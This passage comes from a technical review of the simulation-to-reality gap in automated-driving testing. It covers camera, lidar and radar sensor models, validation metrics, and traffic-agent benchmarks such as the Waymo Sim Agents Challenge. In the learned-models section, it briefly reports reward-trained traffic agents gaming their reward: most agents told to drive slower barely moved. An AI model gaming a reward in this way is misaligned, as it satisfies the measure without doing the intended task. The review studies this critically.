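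*TWICE Dataset* (Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe these recordings. The dataset contains 135 runs on a proving ground and 154 in the laboratory, with more than 220,000 camera images in total. In some scenarios, based on Euro NCAP tests, an electric Smart approached a dummy cyclist, a stationary car or a braking car. In others, it stood still while a car, cyclist, truck or pedestrian moved away from it. Sprinklers produced the rain, and the team compared its drop sizes with those of natural rain.

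The team labelled the objects by projecting each object's measured position into the images. They compared the resulting outlines with detections from the neural network YOLOv4 and corrected the positions where necessary. This catches large errors but makes the reference labels slightly less independent, because labels adjusted towards YOLOv4 may favour similar detectors.

G was mostly positive, so the simulated drives were usually pessimistic. The gap was consistently smaller when the camera filmed a screen than when the image arrived by cable. Reway concludes that moving daytime tests to simulation is justified, but that tests in bad weather need better weather models or real drives.

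The advantage of filming a screen makes sense because the real lens and sensor add their own blur and noise. However, the screen also introduces errors. Novicki Neto and colleagues found significant distortion in the filmed images but none in the injected images, and had to recalibrate the camera. A screen also cannot get as bright as the sun or an oncoming headlight. Some of these errors may cancel errors in the virtual scene, so a smaller G does not necessarily mean that each part of the set-up is more accurate.

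A simulation that is pessimistic on average can still miss real failures, because "mostly positive" leaves room for drives in which perception did better in simulation than in reality. The bias also does not carry over to other set-ups, since CARLA's default camera made a network overconfident in tests by Ulreich and colleagues. A correction factor measured with one simulator, camera and network could therefore make results worse for another combination.

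### Networks that drive from images

End-to-end driving models use a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering commands, so there may be no separate list of detected objects to compare. Researchers can compare the planned paths instead. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this for UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that also output detections, using real images from 14 recorded drives and images rendered from neural reconstructions of the same drives. The paths planned from real and rendered images were very similar.

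UniAD's detection performance was practically the same on both sets of images, while VAD's detection score differed by about 3 points. The test conditions were also favourable, because the rendered camera followed the path from which the scene had been reconstructed. In closed loop, the car may leave that path, and the renderer then has to produce views that the real camera never recorded.

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi and Carste (2026) rebuilt a recorded urban drive in CARLA and tested an end-to-end model on it in closed loop, using either CARLA's own images or images rendered from a reconstruction of the real street. The reconstructed images looked more like the real ones, and with them the model drove more like it had in reality. However, this evidence comes from a single scenario and does not show whether the remaining difference from reality is small enough for a safety test.

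### Finding the cause of a camera error

When a network misses a virtual pedestrian, the cause may be the pedestrian model, the camera model or the network's sensitivity to a harmless difference. Comparing final results cannot separate these causes. Some of the drop in performance may not come from simulation. Gavriel State reported in *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2018) that a detector at NVIDIA scored 89.5% on the company's own images and 74.0% on KITTI, although both sets were real. Another detector, trained on KITTI, fell from 92% on KITTI to 73% on synthetic images. A change of city, camera and labelling can therefore lower a detector's score nearly as much as a change from real to synthetic images. The two drops come from different detectors and training data, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of simulation.

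Engineers can separate the causes by replacing one part at a time. To isolate the camera, they can keep the virtual scene and let a real camera film it from a screen. To isolate the scene, they can pass high-quality photographs of the real one through the simulated camera. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in the following shares of images:

| | Simulated camera | Real camera |
|---|---|---|
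| **Virtual scene** | 70% | 85% |
| **Real scene** | 80% | 90% |

The full gap is 20 percentage points. Replacing the camera model with a real camera recovers 15 points, and then replacing the virtual scene with a real one recovers the other 5. In the opposite order, each replacement recovers 10. The camera model's errors therefore account for 15 points when the scene is virtual and 10 when it is real. Engineers need results for all four combinations of camera and scene to see this difference. The two mixed combinations are only approximations, because a screen showing the virtual scene has limited brightness and a photograph of the real scene already contains the noise and blur of the camera that took it.

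The same approach works for parts of a scene. In the TWICE tests, a car towed the dummy cyclist on the proving ground, and the team ran the laboratory versions with and without that car. Comparing the two shows how much the car affects detection of the cyclist. The doctoral dissertation *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* also separates several influences on the gap and finds that factors which impair visual detection strongly affect whether a network detects pedestrians.

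Testers can also keep the street real and simulate only one object. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) inserts virtual obstacles into the live camera images of a real car. The researchers placed a real obstacle and then its virtual copy in the same position, kept the starting point and planned path the same, and compared the images, the perception output and the braking. The car stopped without a collision both times, but its trajectory differed slightly. Because the camera, the car and the rest of the street are the same, any systematic difference must come from the inserted object. Small differences can also come from the car's own variation between runs.

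*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests whole driving systems, both modular and end-to-end, on a small-scale vehicle. In hundreds of matched tests, replacing the simulated vehicle with the real one made steering and braking more realistic, but the perception errors remained. Blending virtual objects into real sensor data gave the most realistic perception. Findings about a small vehicle's motion transfer poorly to a full-size car, but the experiment separates motion errors from perception errors.

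Engineers can examine the network's sensitivity by running another network on the same images, as *NeuroNCAP* did with UniAD and VAD. If only one of them does worse on simulated images than on real ones, that network is probably sensitive to a difference that doesn't affect the other. The simulator is still unsuitable for testing the sensitive network, even if its images are good enough for the other. Retraining the sensitive network on simulated images might remove the drop in performance, but the engineers would then be testing a different network, and the simulator would be no more accurate.

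## Lidar and radar

Lidar and radar send out a signal and measure its echo, whereas a camera collects light already in the scene. A simulator has to reproduce the signal's path to an object and back, and calculate whether the echo is strong enough for the sensor to register. The result is a point cloud, a list of the positions from which echoes appear to come. Perception software must then identify which points belong to a pedestrian.

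### How the two sensors measure

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared light. If an echo returns after a time Δt, the object is at a distance of

d = c·Δt/2

where c is the speed of light, so one nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres. Many lidars on automated cars turn a column of lasers through a full circle about ten times a second. Each point also has an intensity, which is the strength of its echo. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the received power as

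P_r = P_t·D²·η·σ / (4π·R⁴·β²)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, D the diameter of the receiver's opening, η the fraction of power left after losses in the air and the sensor, σ the target's effective reflecting area, R the distance and β the width of the beam. The echo of an object smaller than the beam therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance. A larger object intercepts the whole beam, so its echo weakens only with the square of distance. If an echo does not stand out from the background light, the lidar records no point.

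A car's radar sends out radio waves, usually at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength λ is 3.9 millimetres. The echo's delay gives the distance, and slight differences between the signals at several antennas give the direction. An object approaching at speed v raises the echo's frequency by 2v/λ (the Doppler shift), or 5.1 kHz at 10 m/s, so the radar measures speed directly. Radio waves pass through fog much better than light does, but radar has coarse angular resolution. If it can only separate directions at least 4° apart, two cars driving side by side 50 metres ahead at the same speed may appear as one.

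### Ideal, statistical and ray-based models

An ideal sensor model takes the true positions of objects from the simulator and lists those within the sensor's range and field of view, without simulating the signal. This is fast and often sufficient for testing a planner, but unlike a real sensor, the model never misses a visible pedestrian.

Statistical models add errors with the frequency and size measured on a real sensor. For example, *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that deletes each lidar point with a set probability, adds random noise and outliers, and can remove whole regions to imitate an obstruction. Such a model can match the overall error rate but put the errors in the wrong places. If it does not account for clothing color, it will delete no more points from a pedestrian in black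 than from one in white, even if a real lidar would lose more from the one in black.

Ray-based physical models follow rays from the sensor to the surfaces they hit. They need the shape and reflectivity of every surface, and they take much more computing time than statistical models. Magosi and colleagues explain that ray-based models approximate Maxwell's equations for electromagnetic waves because exact solutions exist for only a few shapes. Simple ray optics leaves out scattering, so developers must add a separate model for it. A ray-based model with the wrong material values can be less accurate than a good statistical model.

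### Missing and misplaced lidar points

In *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) replayed real drives of driverless race cars in a simulator, so the cars' positions were the same in the real and simulated data. Another car on the track had an average of 219 lidar points in the real scans and 251 in the simulated ones, which suggests that the real sensor lost about 13% of the points. Tyres lost many points because they are dark and the beam hits parts of them at a shallow angle.

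A detector trained on real scans had an average precision of 52.0% on real scans and 62.5% on simulated ones, where missed and false detections both lower the score. The simulated scans were easier, so testing with them would create false confidence. Part of the difference may come from labelling errors, because some cars in the real data were marked in the wrong place, in one case by about 0.8 metres.

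Huch and colleagues then altered the simulated scans used for training. Adding 2 centimetres of noise to the distances raised a detector's score on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting a random 20% of the points did not improve detection, although it made the simulated point clouds more similar to the real ones by one common measure.

Random deletion probably fails because real points go missing from particular surfaces. *LiDARsim* (2020) trained a network to predict which points a real lidar would lose, which improved detection by 2 percentage points over random deletion. *PCGen* (2022) used a similar network to raise a detection score from 42.2% to 44.9%, compared with 48.2% for real data. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) used a network that also predicts intensity, so that glass loses points and number plates return strong echoes.

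A lidar beam widens with distance, and at the edge of an object it may hit both the object and the background. The sensor can then report a point in the empty space between them. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) identifies this as the main distortion in a humanoid robot's lidar, whose beam spreads by 0.625°, or 11 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. The paper's training simulation moves a fifth of the points at edges by up to 70% of the way to the background. With a pedestrian at 10 metres and a wall at 20, false points could appear 10 to 17 metres away. The same effect occurs in a car's lidar, but simulating it requires values specific to that sensor.

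Some newer simulators reconstruct the scene from recorded scans instead of modelling each surface. With *LiDAR-GS* (2024), a detector scored 87.67 on reconstructed scans and 87.70 on the real ones from the same drive. Average scores can be this close even if the detector misses different cars in the real and reconstructed scans.

### Changing one lidar effect at a time

Manivasagam and colleagues compared detections from real and simulated lidar scans object by object. They recorded twenty 20-second drives on a California highway with three lidars, rebuilt the drives in simulation, and ran the same driving software on both versions. They treated the detections from the real scans as correct and calculated the average precision of those from the simulated scans, so a value of 1 would mean identical detections. They also compared the positions the software planned for five seconds ahead.

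They examined effects such as missing returns by copying them from the real scan into the simulated one. For example, they deleted every simulated point that had no real counterpart. This shows how much a perfect model of the effect would help, although no such model exists. They examined the scanning motion and the shapes of vehicles by changing the simulator itself.

| Change to the simulated scan | Detection agreement | Difference in planned position (m) |
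|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Delete points the real lidar missed | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| Add secondary echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Add spurious points | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Correct the distances | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Delete missed points and correct the distances | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Ignore other road users' motion during a scan | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| Ignore the test car's own motion during a scan | 0.77 | 3.15 |
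| Space the lasers evenly instead of as measured | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| Use purchased 3D models of vehicles | 0.68 | 3.41 |

Detection was affected most when the simulator ignored the motion of other road users. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres while the lidar turns once, so its points can be metres away from where a simulator that ignores this motion would put them. Ignoring the test car's own motion also shifts the points, but it hardly affected detection because the software received scans already corrected for that motion. The result might differ for software that uses uncorrected scans.

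Secondary echoes occur when a pulse reflects from more than one surface, such as a window and the seat behind it. They made up only about 5% of the points but brought the planned positions half a metre closer together. The spurious points improved detection agreement more but left the plans as far apart as before. The lidar effects that most influence detection can therefore differ from those that most influence driving.

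Deleting missed points was slightly harmful by itself but helped once the distances were correct, perhaps because two errors had partly cancelled each other out. Correcting the distances removes noise as well as errors in shape and material, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The study shows that average scores can be misleading. When the researchers corrected the distances, the difference between the detector's average precision on real and simulated scans grew from 0.047 to 0.052, even though the individual detections agreed much better. The study's main limits are its size, less than seven minutes of highway driving, and its open-loop design.

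### The same pedestrian on different ground

Even when a simulation puts the right number of lidar points on a pedestrian, the detection can still be wrong. The evidence comes from DIVP, a Japanese project that models the environment, the signal and the sensor together. It involves twelve organisations from industry and academia, according to SIP-adus' *Safety Assurance*. The DIVP Consortium's *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform*, a report on fiscal year 2020, describes tests in which a minivan with a lidar approached a pedestrian dummy.

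The real and simulated scans had almost the same number of points on the dummy at distances up to 100 metres. But in a crossing scenario, the perception software detected the simulated dummy from about 70 metres and the real one only from about 60. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers those 10 metres in 0.36 seconds. The engineers suspected that the points around the dummy caused the difference, so they reduced the reflectivity of the simulated ground and changed nothing else. The detection distance for the simulated dummy fell from 70 to 52.5 metres.

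With another lidar, the real and simulated detection distances for the standard dummy were within 2.5 metres of each other. When the dummy wore a black leather jacket, they were 12.5 metres apart. Measurements showed that the leather reflects light much more like a mirror than it does in the model, although the dummy's legs also had a different shape in the simulation. The intensity of nearby points did not match either, but the engineers considered this harmless to detection. Given the result with the ground, it would be safer to test that assumption.

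The DIVP engineers had first checked the second lidar's model in a laboratory against a flat panel of known reflectivity, which rules out many errors in the scene. *VIVID WhitePaper* (2024), from a Japanese–German cooperation, similarly starts with parts of the model in the laboratory and ends with the complete model on a real vehicle.

### Rain, fog and spray

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and back, so the echo from an object at distance d is reduced to a fraction e^(−2βd) of its normal strength, where β is now the density of the fog. If visibility is 20 metres and the fog affects infrared and visible light equally, an object 10 metres away returns only 5% of its normal echo but keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image. Droplets also reflect light, which can produce false points in front of the object.

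The DIVP engineers measured these effects in a rain facility at up to 300 millimetres an hour, with a target 40 metres away. Heavier rain weakened the echo and added false points, but larger drops interfered less than smaller ones because the same amount of water blocks less light when it falls in larger drops. They therefore calculate the loss from the volume of water in the air, which they derive from the number, size and speed of the drops. Rain also wets the sensor's window and the target, which can hide objects, and a puddle can produce a mirror image of a car.

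Spray is harder to model because the amount depends on more than rainfall. The final report of the DIVP Consortium's *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform*, which covers 2018 to 2022, lists the radar checks for rain as completed but not the camera checks for spray and falling snow.

### Why radar points do not match one by one

A car reflects radar from several places at once, such as the bumper and the wheel arches, and these echoes can reinforce or cancel one another. If one part moves a millimetre farther from the radar relative to another, its echo travels two millimetres farther, about half a wavelength, and two echoes that reinforced each other will cancel. When the parts are 1.5 metres apart, turning the car by 0.04° is enough to cause this change. Track instruments measure position to about 2 centimetres, so testers cannot give a simulator positions precise enough to predict each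 echo.

The strength of a car's radar reflection changes sharply with the viewing angle, and individual points appear and disappear between scans. It therefore makes more sense to compare the number and distribution of simulated and real points over many scans than to match individual points.

Radar signals also take indirect routes, an effect known as multipath. If an echo from the car ahead bounces off a tunnel wall on its way back, the radar places a ghost target behind the wall. A signal that makes two round trips between the test car and a car 10 metres ahead creates a ghost at 20 metres with twice the relative speed. Unwanted echoes from the road, manhole covers or rain are called clutter.

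DIVP's simulation of a Tokyo expressway reproduced a ghost caused by a wall, but in 2020 the engineers had not yet checked the strength of such ghosts. Strength matters because it affects whether a ghost exceeds the detection threshold and can make the car brake unnecessarily. In an emergency-braking test at 25 km/h, the software's estimates of relative speed were almost the same with real and simulated radar data. Its position estimates were less accurate, and the engineers found that they depended on how the 3D models were divided into parts and assigned reflective properties. By 2020, the platform could reproduce 143 of the 335 scenarios that the consortium had identified as difficult for sensors.

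Radar speed measurements wrap around beyond a certain limit. If a radar can measure from −50 to 50 km/h, an object approaching at 80 km/h appears to be moving away at 20 km/h. A model without this error would make the radar look better than it is. NVIDIA checked its radar model at 10, 40 and 80 km/h and reports that the average and spread of the simulated speeds agreed well with measurements, including the wrapping at higher speeds.

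### The Graz evaluation on a Hungarian highway

Magosi and colleagues compared a Continental radar with the ray-based radar model in CarMaker. On a closed highway, a test car followed another at 30 km/h. The car in front then accelerated to 40, 60, 80 or 100 km/h and pulled away until it was 250 metres ahead. The team replayed the recorded paths in a detailed virtual copy of the road and kept only the radar points in a rectangle around the car in front. For each point, they calculated how much its position and speed differed from the reference measurement.

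They compared the distributions of these deviations using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated points in each interval, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance is

D = √[ ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) ]

It is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions that do not overlap.

| Radar mode and range | Position along the road | Sideways position | Relative speed |
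|---|---|---|---|
| Near range, 0–60 m | 54.8% | 53.1% | 51.0% |
| Far range, 0–60 m | 46.5% | 65.1% | 34.2% |
| Far range, 60–200 m | 44.1% | 52.8% | 25.6% |

For two bell curves of equal width, a distance of 50% means their centres are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. The differences are therefore large, except for relative speed at long range. Unlike the area validation metric, this measure has no physical unit. Two narrow distributions that do not overlap score 100% whether they are 10 centimetres or 10 metres apart.

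The results are not a fair test of the radar model either, because the team set it up from the real radar's data sheet without tuning it, used only one manoeuvre, and left roadside objects out of the virtual scene. They did not test multipath or the separation of close objects. They also compared only the radar points, so the percentages do not show whether perception software would have tracked the car differently.

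### Comparing points and tracks in layers

Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, compare real and simulated radar points, as well as the object tracks computed from them. They drive a scenario on a proving ground, with accurate satellite navigation in every vehicle, and replay it in simulation with a radar model. Then they feed the real and simulated points into the same tracking software, which groups points into objects and follows them over time.

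Each comparison has an overall level and a detailed one. For the tracks, the overall level measures how much the estimated vehicle outlines overlap and combines errors in position and in the number of objects into one score. The detailed level measures the position errors in each direction and the number of objects separately. For the points, the overall level measures how far apart the two point clouds are, and the detailed level compares the number of points and the distributions of distance, angle and speed. Ngo and colleagues rescale every result to between 0 (no deviation) and 1, average the results within each level, and then average the four levels to get an overall gap, G. This differs from Reway's camera metric of the same name.

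They tried the method on an ideal model, a data-driven statistical model and a ray-based one, with a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. Averaging their published results by level gives these values:

| Level | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks, overall | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tracks, in detail | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Points, overall | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
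| Points, in detail | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Overall gap G | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ideal model has the least realistic points but the best overlap between outlines. This is probably because Ngo and colleagues had tuned the tracker to real radar data, so it removes most of the real sensor's errors, and the ideal model has no errors to remove. Both tracks are therefore close to the car's true path. In a scene with ghosts or hidden vehicles, the tracker might not remove the real errors, and the tracks would then no longer agree. Good tracks from unrealistic points are thus a reason not to rely on the model in harder scenes.

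The data-driven model has the opposite problem. Its points are very close to the real ones overall, but the tracker estimates the car's outline poorly from them, so they must differ in some property the tracker depends on. The ray-based model's points lie mostly along the visible edge of the car, which shifts the whole track to one side. Engineers who compared only the tracks would see this shift but not its cause.

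The overall gap G depends heavily on weighting the four levels equally. If only the two track levels counted, the ideal model would have the smallest gap, at 0.30, followed by the ray-based model at 0.31 and the data-driven model at 0.33. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some uses may call for different weights. The separate results for the four levels are more useful than G for deciding whether a model is fit for a particular test.

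In further scenarios, the ray-based model usually had the smallest gap, but the data-driven model did best when several vehicles crossed in front of the radar. All three models did worse with several vehicles than with one. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the models were too simple to include effects such as multipath. A radar model that passes tests with a single target therefore still needs testing in traffic.

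## Other road users

The same brake command on the same road produces nearly the same stop every time, so engineers can compare a simulated stop with a measured one. People are less consistent. If drivers waiting to turn left see the same four-second gap in oncoming traffic, some turn and others wait, and a driver who turns today may wait tomorrow. A simulation can therefore be accurate even if a simulated driver waits where a recorded driver turned, but it is wrong if 90 out of 100 simulated drivers wait where only 40 out of 100 real drivers would.

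Engineers therefore have to compare distributions of behaviour, but traffic hardly ever repeats a situation exactly. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which sets the rules for a public contest for traffic models, points out that a recording contains only one future for each history, while a simulator can generate any number. Track tests help little, because most of the other road users on a test track are dummies that follow fixed paths.

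### Replayed traffic

The easiest way to get human behaviour into a simulator is to replay recorded traffic. Suppose a recording shows a test car with another car 20 metres behind it, both at 50 km/h, and neither brakes. Engineers then run new software in the same scene, and it brakes at 3 m/s² after detecting a pedestrian at the kerb. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the test car 3.7 seconds later, when it is travelling 39 km/h faster than the test car. A real driver who braked equally hard after a one-second delay would have stopped 6 metres behind the test car.

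Replay can also produce false confidence. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the test car merge, the replayed driver slows down even when the new software merges late, although a real driver might have closed the gap by then.

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the test car's recorded and simulated motion "pose divergence". They found that replayed road users tend to seem much more aggressive than real ones. Replay is therefore suitable only while the test car stays close to its recorded path.

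### Rule-based and calibrated models

A rule-based model calculates each road user's next move from a formula. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators such as CARLA and SUMO typically use either simple rules or replay. A common rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model:

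dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]  with  s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the distance to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The driver wants a distance of s₀ at standstill and a time gap of T when moving, accelerates at up to a, and finds braking at b comfortable.

This driver is never distracted and reacts without delay. Montali and colleagues describe such road users as overly accommodating, so an ADS that cuts in too closely may not cause a crash. With typical values (T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s²), if a driver is travelling at a desired speed of 50 km/h and a car cuts in 5 metres ahead at the same speed, the driver brakes at 21 m/s², more than twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road. Unless the simulator limits the braking, the driver will avoid crashes that no real driver could.

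Engineers can calibrate the parameters with recorded traffic, but fitting one average driver leaves out the dangerous ones. Suppose half of all drivers leave a time gap of 1 second and half leave 2 seconds. If the car ahead brakes hard and each driver brakes equally hard 1.2 seconds later, those with the 1-second gap will hit it. If every simulated driver leaves the average gap of 1.5 seconds, none will hit it. Engineers therefore need to calibrate the spread of the parameters as well as their averages.

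Even then, the formula limits what the simulated drivers can do. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that rule-based models capture overall traffic patterns but do not easily reproduce the full variety of individual behaviour. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that SUMO reproduced how drivers yield at a roundabout much less accurately than a neural network did.

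### Learned models

Most learned models imitate people. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a neural network π receives N recorded situations sᵢ and learns to predict the action aᵢ that the human took in each. Training minimises the average error ℓ:

L = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The network's training data contains only situations from human driving. In closed loop, the network's small errors lead it into situations outside this data, where its predictions get worse. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that after eight seconds, its simulated road users were off the road up to 1.9 times as often as those in the recordings.

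Developers can instead let simulated drivers practise against one another and reward them for good driving. This reduces drift, but the drivers may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Lu and colleagues' model uses similar rewards to learn driving styles that users can request, such as lower speeds. In an early version, 76% of the road users that were told to go slower hardly moved.

Learned models also tend to lack information that real drivers have. Most receive only a map and the positions and outlines of other road users, but a driver may slow down at a blind corner in case something is hidden around it. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) added predictions from lidar data to address this. In scenes with many hidden road users, its collision rate was 15%, compared with 58% for a model that used only recorded paths.

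Over all scenes, AutoWorld's collision rate was 8% in eight-second simulations, and the rates of six other traffic models were between 24% and 37%. Even 8% is far above the rate in real traffic, which makes it hard to tell whether the driving software or the simulated traffic is at fault in a collision. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues connected the same rule-based planner to two traffic models, its collision rate with other road users was 10% with AutoWorld and 35% with Nexus. The difference must come entirely from the traffic model.

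### How Waymo scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, is a widely used benchmark for these models. Each entrant's model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The simulations include up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which receive the updated scene every tenth of a second. Waymo requires entrants to keep the model that drives the test car separate from the traffic model, so that developers could in principle substitute other driving software.

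The scoring software compares the following features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest road user, and time to collision (vehicles only) |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, and running a red light (vehicles only, added in 2025) |

For each road user and feature, the software sorts the values from the 32 runs into a histogram. It then finds the share p of simulated values in the same interval as the recorded value. If a recorded car drove at 9 m/s and a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that interval, p is 0.25. For a feature that changes over T time steps, the score is

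m = exp[ (1/T) · Σ log p_t ]

The score uses a logarithm, so it drops sharply if the real road user did something that the simulation almost never produces. The combined score is a weighted average over all features and scenes. Collisions and leaving the road each have a quarter of the weight, according to *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, a critique by the traffic-model researcher Cornelisse.

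Even 32 exact copies of the recording do not score 1. The histogram pools the values from all eight seconds, so a car whose speed changes will fill several intervals. The table shows results published in 2026 by Lu and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues:

| Model | Motion | Interaction | Map | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
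| Lu and colleagues' controllable model | 0.4732 | 0.7482 | 0.8091 | 0.7145 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 | 0.7865 |
| Copies of the recording | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

The best models' scores are about nine-tenths of the way from the score for constant motion to the score for a copy of the recording. Lu and colleagues took the score for the copy from a 2024 paper, so it may predate the latest change to the metric. Five models score between 0.7852 and 0.7865, a range too narrow to matter when choosing a simulator. SUMO's rules scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metric, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

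### What a high score leaves untested

The challenge leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Entrants also control the test car themselves, so the score does not show how the traffic would react to someone else's driving software. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the score covers only selected road users, and a model's behaviour in the rest of the scene has to be checked separately.

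Rare conflicts are the most serious omission. The dataset comes from 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours. If the recording cars averaged 30 miles per hour and crashed as often as the average driver in Michigan, at 3 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes in that time would be about 0.05. A model can therefore score highly without learning how a crash develops. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that crashes and severe near-crashes are extremely rare even in datasets covering tens of millions of miles.

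Several entrants in 2023 also designed their models to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this cuts off the tail of the distribution, which in real traffic includes distracted drivers. One entry discarded simulated futures that contained collisions, and doing so could also hide crashes caused by the test car.

The collisions in the data are mostly errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of recorded paths and a departure from the road in 16.3%, and attributes them to labelling errors. Models gain points by reproducing these errors. When Cornelisse removed every collision and road departure from the recorded paths, they scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The number of collisions within a run also has little effect on the score. One collision in each of the 32 runs lowered a perfect copy's score from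 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every time step of a single run barely changed it.

A model with a higher score can therefore drive worse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model scored 0.755, while drivers that had learned mainly by practising against one another scored 0.725, but the imitation model collided more often.

### Checking against crashes and near misses

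Crash records provide a more direct test. Yan and colleagues used roadside sensors to record traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. The roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Simulated vehicles controlled by a network trained on this traffic crashed far too often, so the researchers added a check for impending collisions. In most cases a second network corrects the vehicles' movements, but with a certain probability the simulation lets the conflict happen.

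In about 15,000 simulated hours, the vehicles had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports. For near misses, the team compared how often vehicles came within 10 metres of each other and the post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Both distributions were close to those measured in reality.

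The simulated crash rate matches the real one mostly because the team tuned the probability of letting conflicts happen so that the crash rate and crash types would fit the real data. The near misses are better evidence, although they come from the same roundabout. The team also modelled a roundabout in Germany, but checked only normal driving there.

The same caution applies to a newer simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads. According to Part I (2026), they adjust the probabilities of human errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches the recorded one. This assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. They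 had no real data on normal driving, such as speeds and traffic density, to compare with the simulation.

They then used this traffic to test Autoware, an open-source ADS. To avoid simulating billions of miles, they made other road users behave dangerously much more often than in reality and corrected for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. For n simulated runs, the crash probability per run is approximately

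P ≈ (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that run in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the dangerous version. If the traffic model makes a certain cut-in half as likely as it really is, crashes from that cut-in count only half as much as they should.

Autoware had about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so it would still be far worse than a human driver even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten. But for a system about as safe as a human, an error of a factor of two could reverse the conclusion. Crash records mostly describe conflicts between human drivers, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently around an automated vehicle.

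### Pedestrians in virtual reality

Researchers can study such encounters safely by putting real people into the simulation with a virtual-reality headset, provided the participants behave as they would on a street. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*. They had 18 people aged 24 to 62 cross a real street at the University of Alcalá in Spain and a virtual copy of it in CARLA.

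An automated car approached at 30 km/h and braked at 0.9 or 1.8 m/s², so it started slowing down about 39 or 19 metres before the crosswalk. In half of the trials, a light on the car changed from red to green to show that it would stop. The team measured where participants looked, how they walked and how far away the car was when they decided to cross, and asked how safe they felt.

| Measure | Without the light signal | With the light signal |
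|---|---|---|
| Time watching the car before deciding | Longer in virtual reality, but clearly so only with gentle braking | No clear difference |
| Distance to the car when deciding | Shorter in virtual reality | No clear difference |
| Time watching the car while crossing | Longer in virtual reality | Longer in virtual reality |
| Walking pace | Slightly slower in virtual reality | Slightly slower in virtual reality |
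| Feeling of safety | Lower in virtual reality, but clearly so only with gentle braking | No clear difference |

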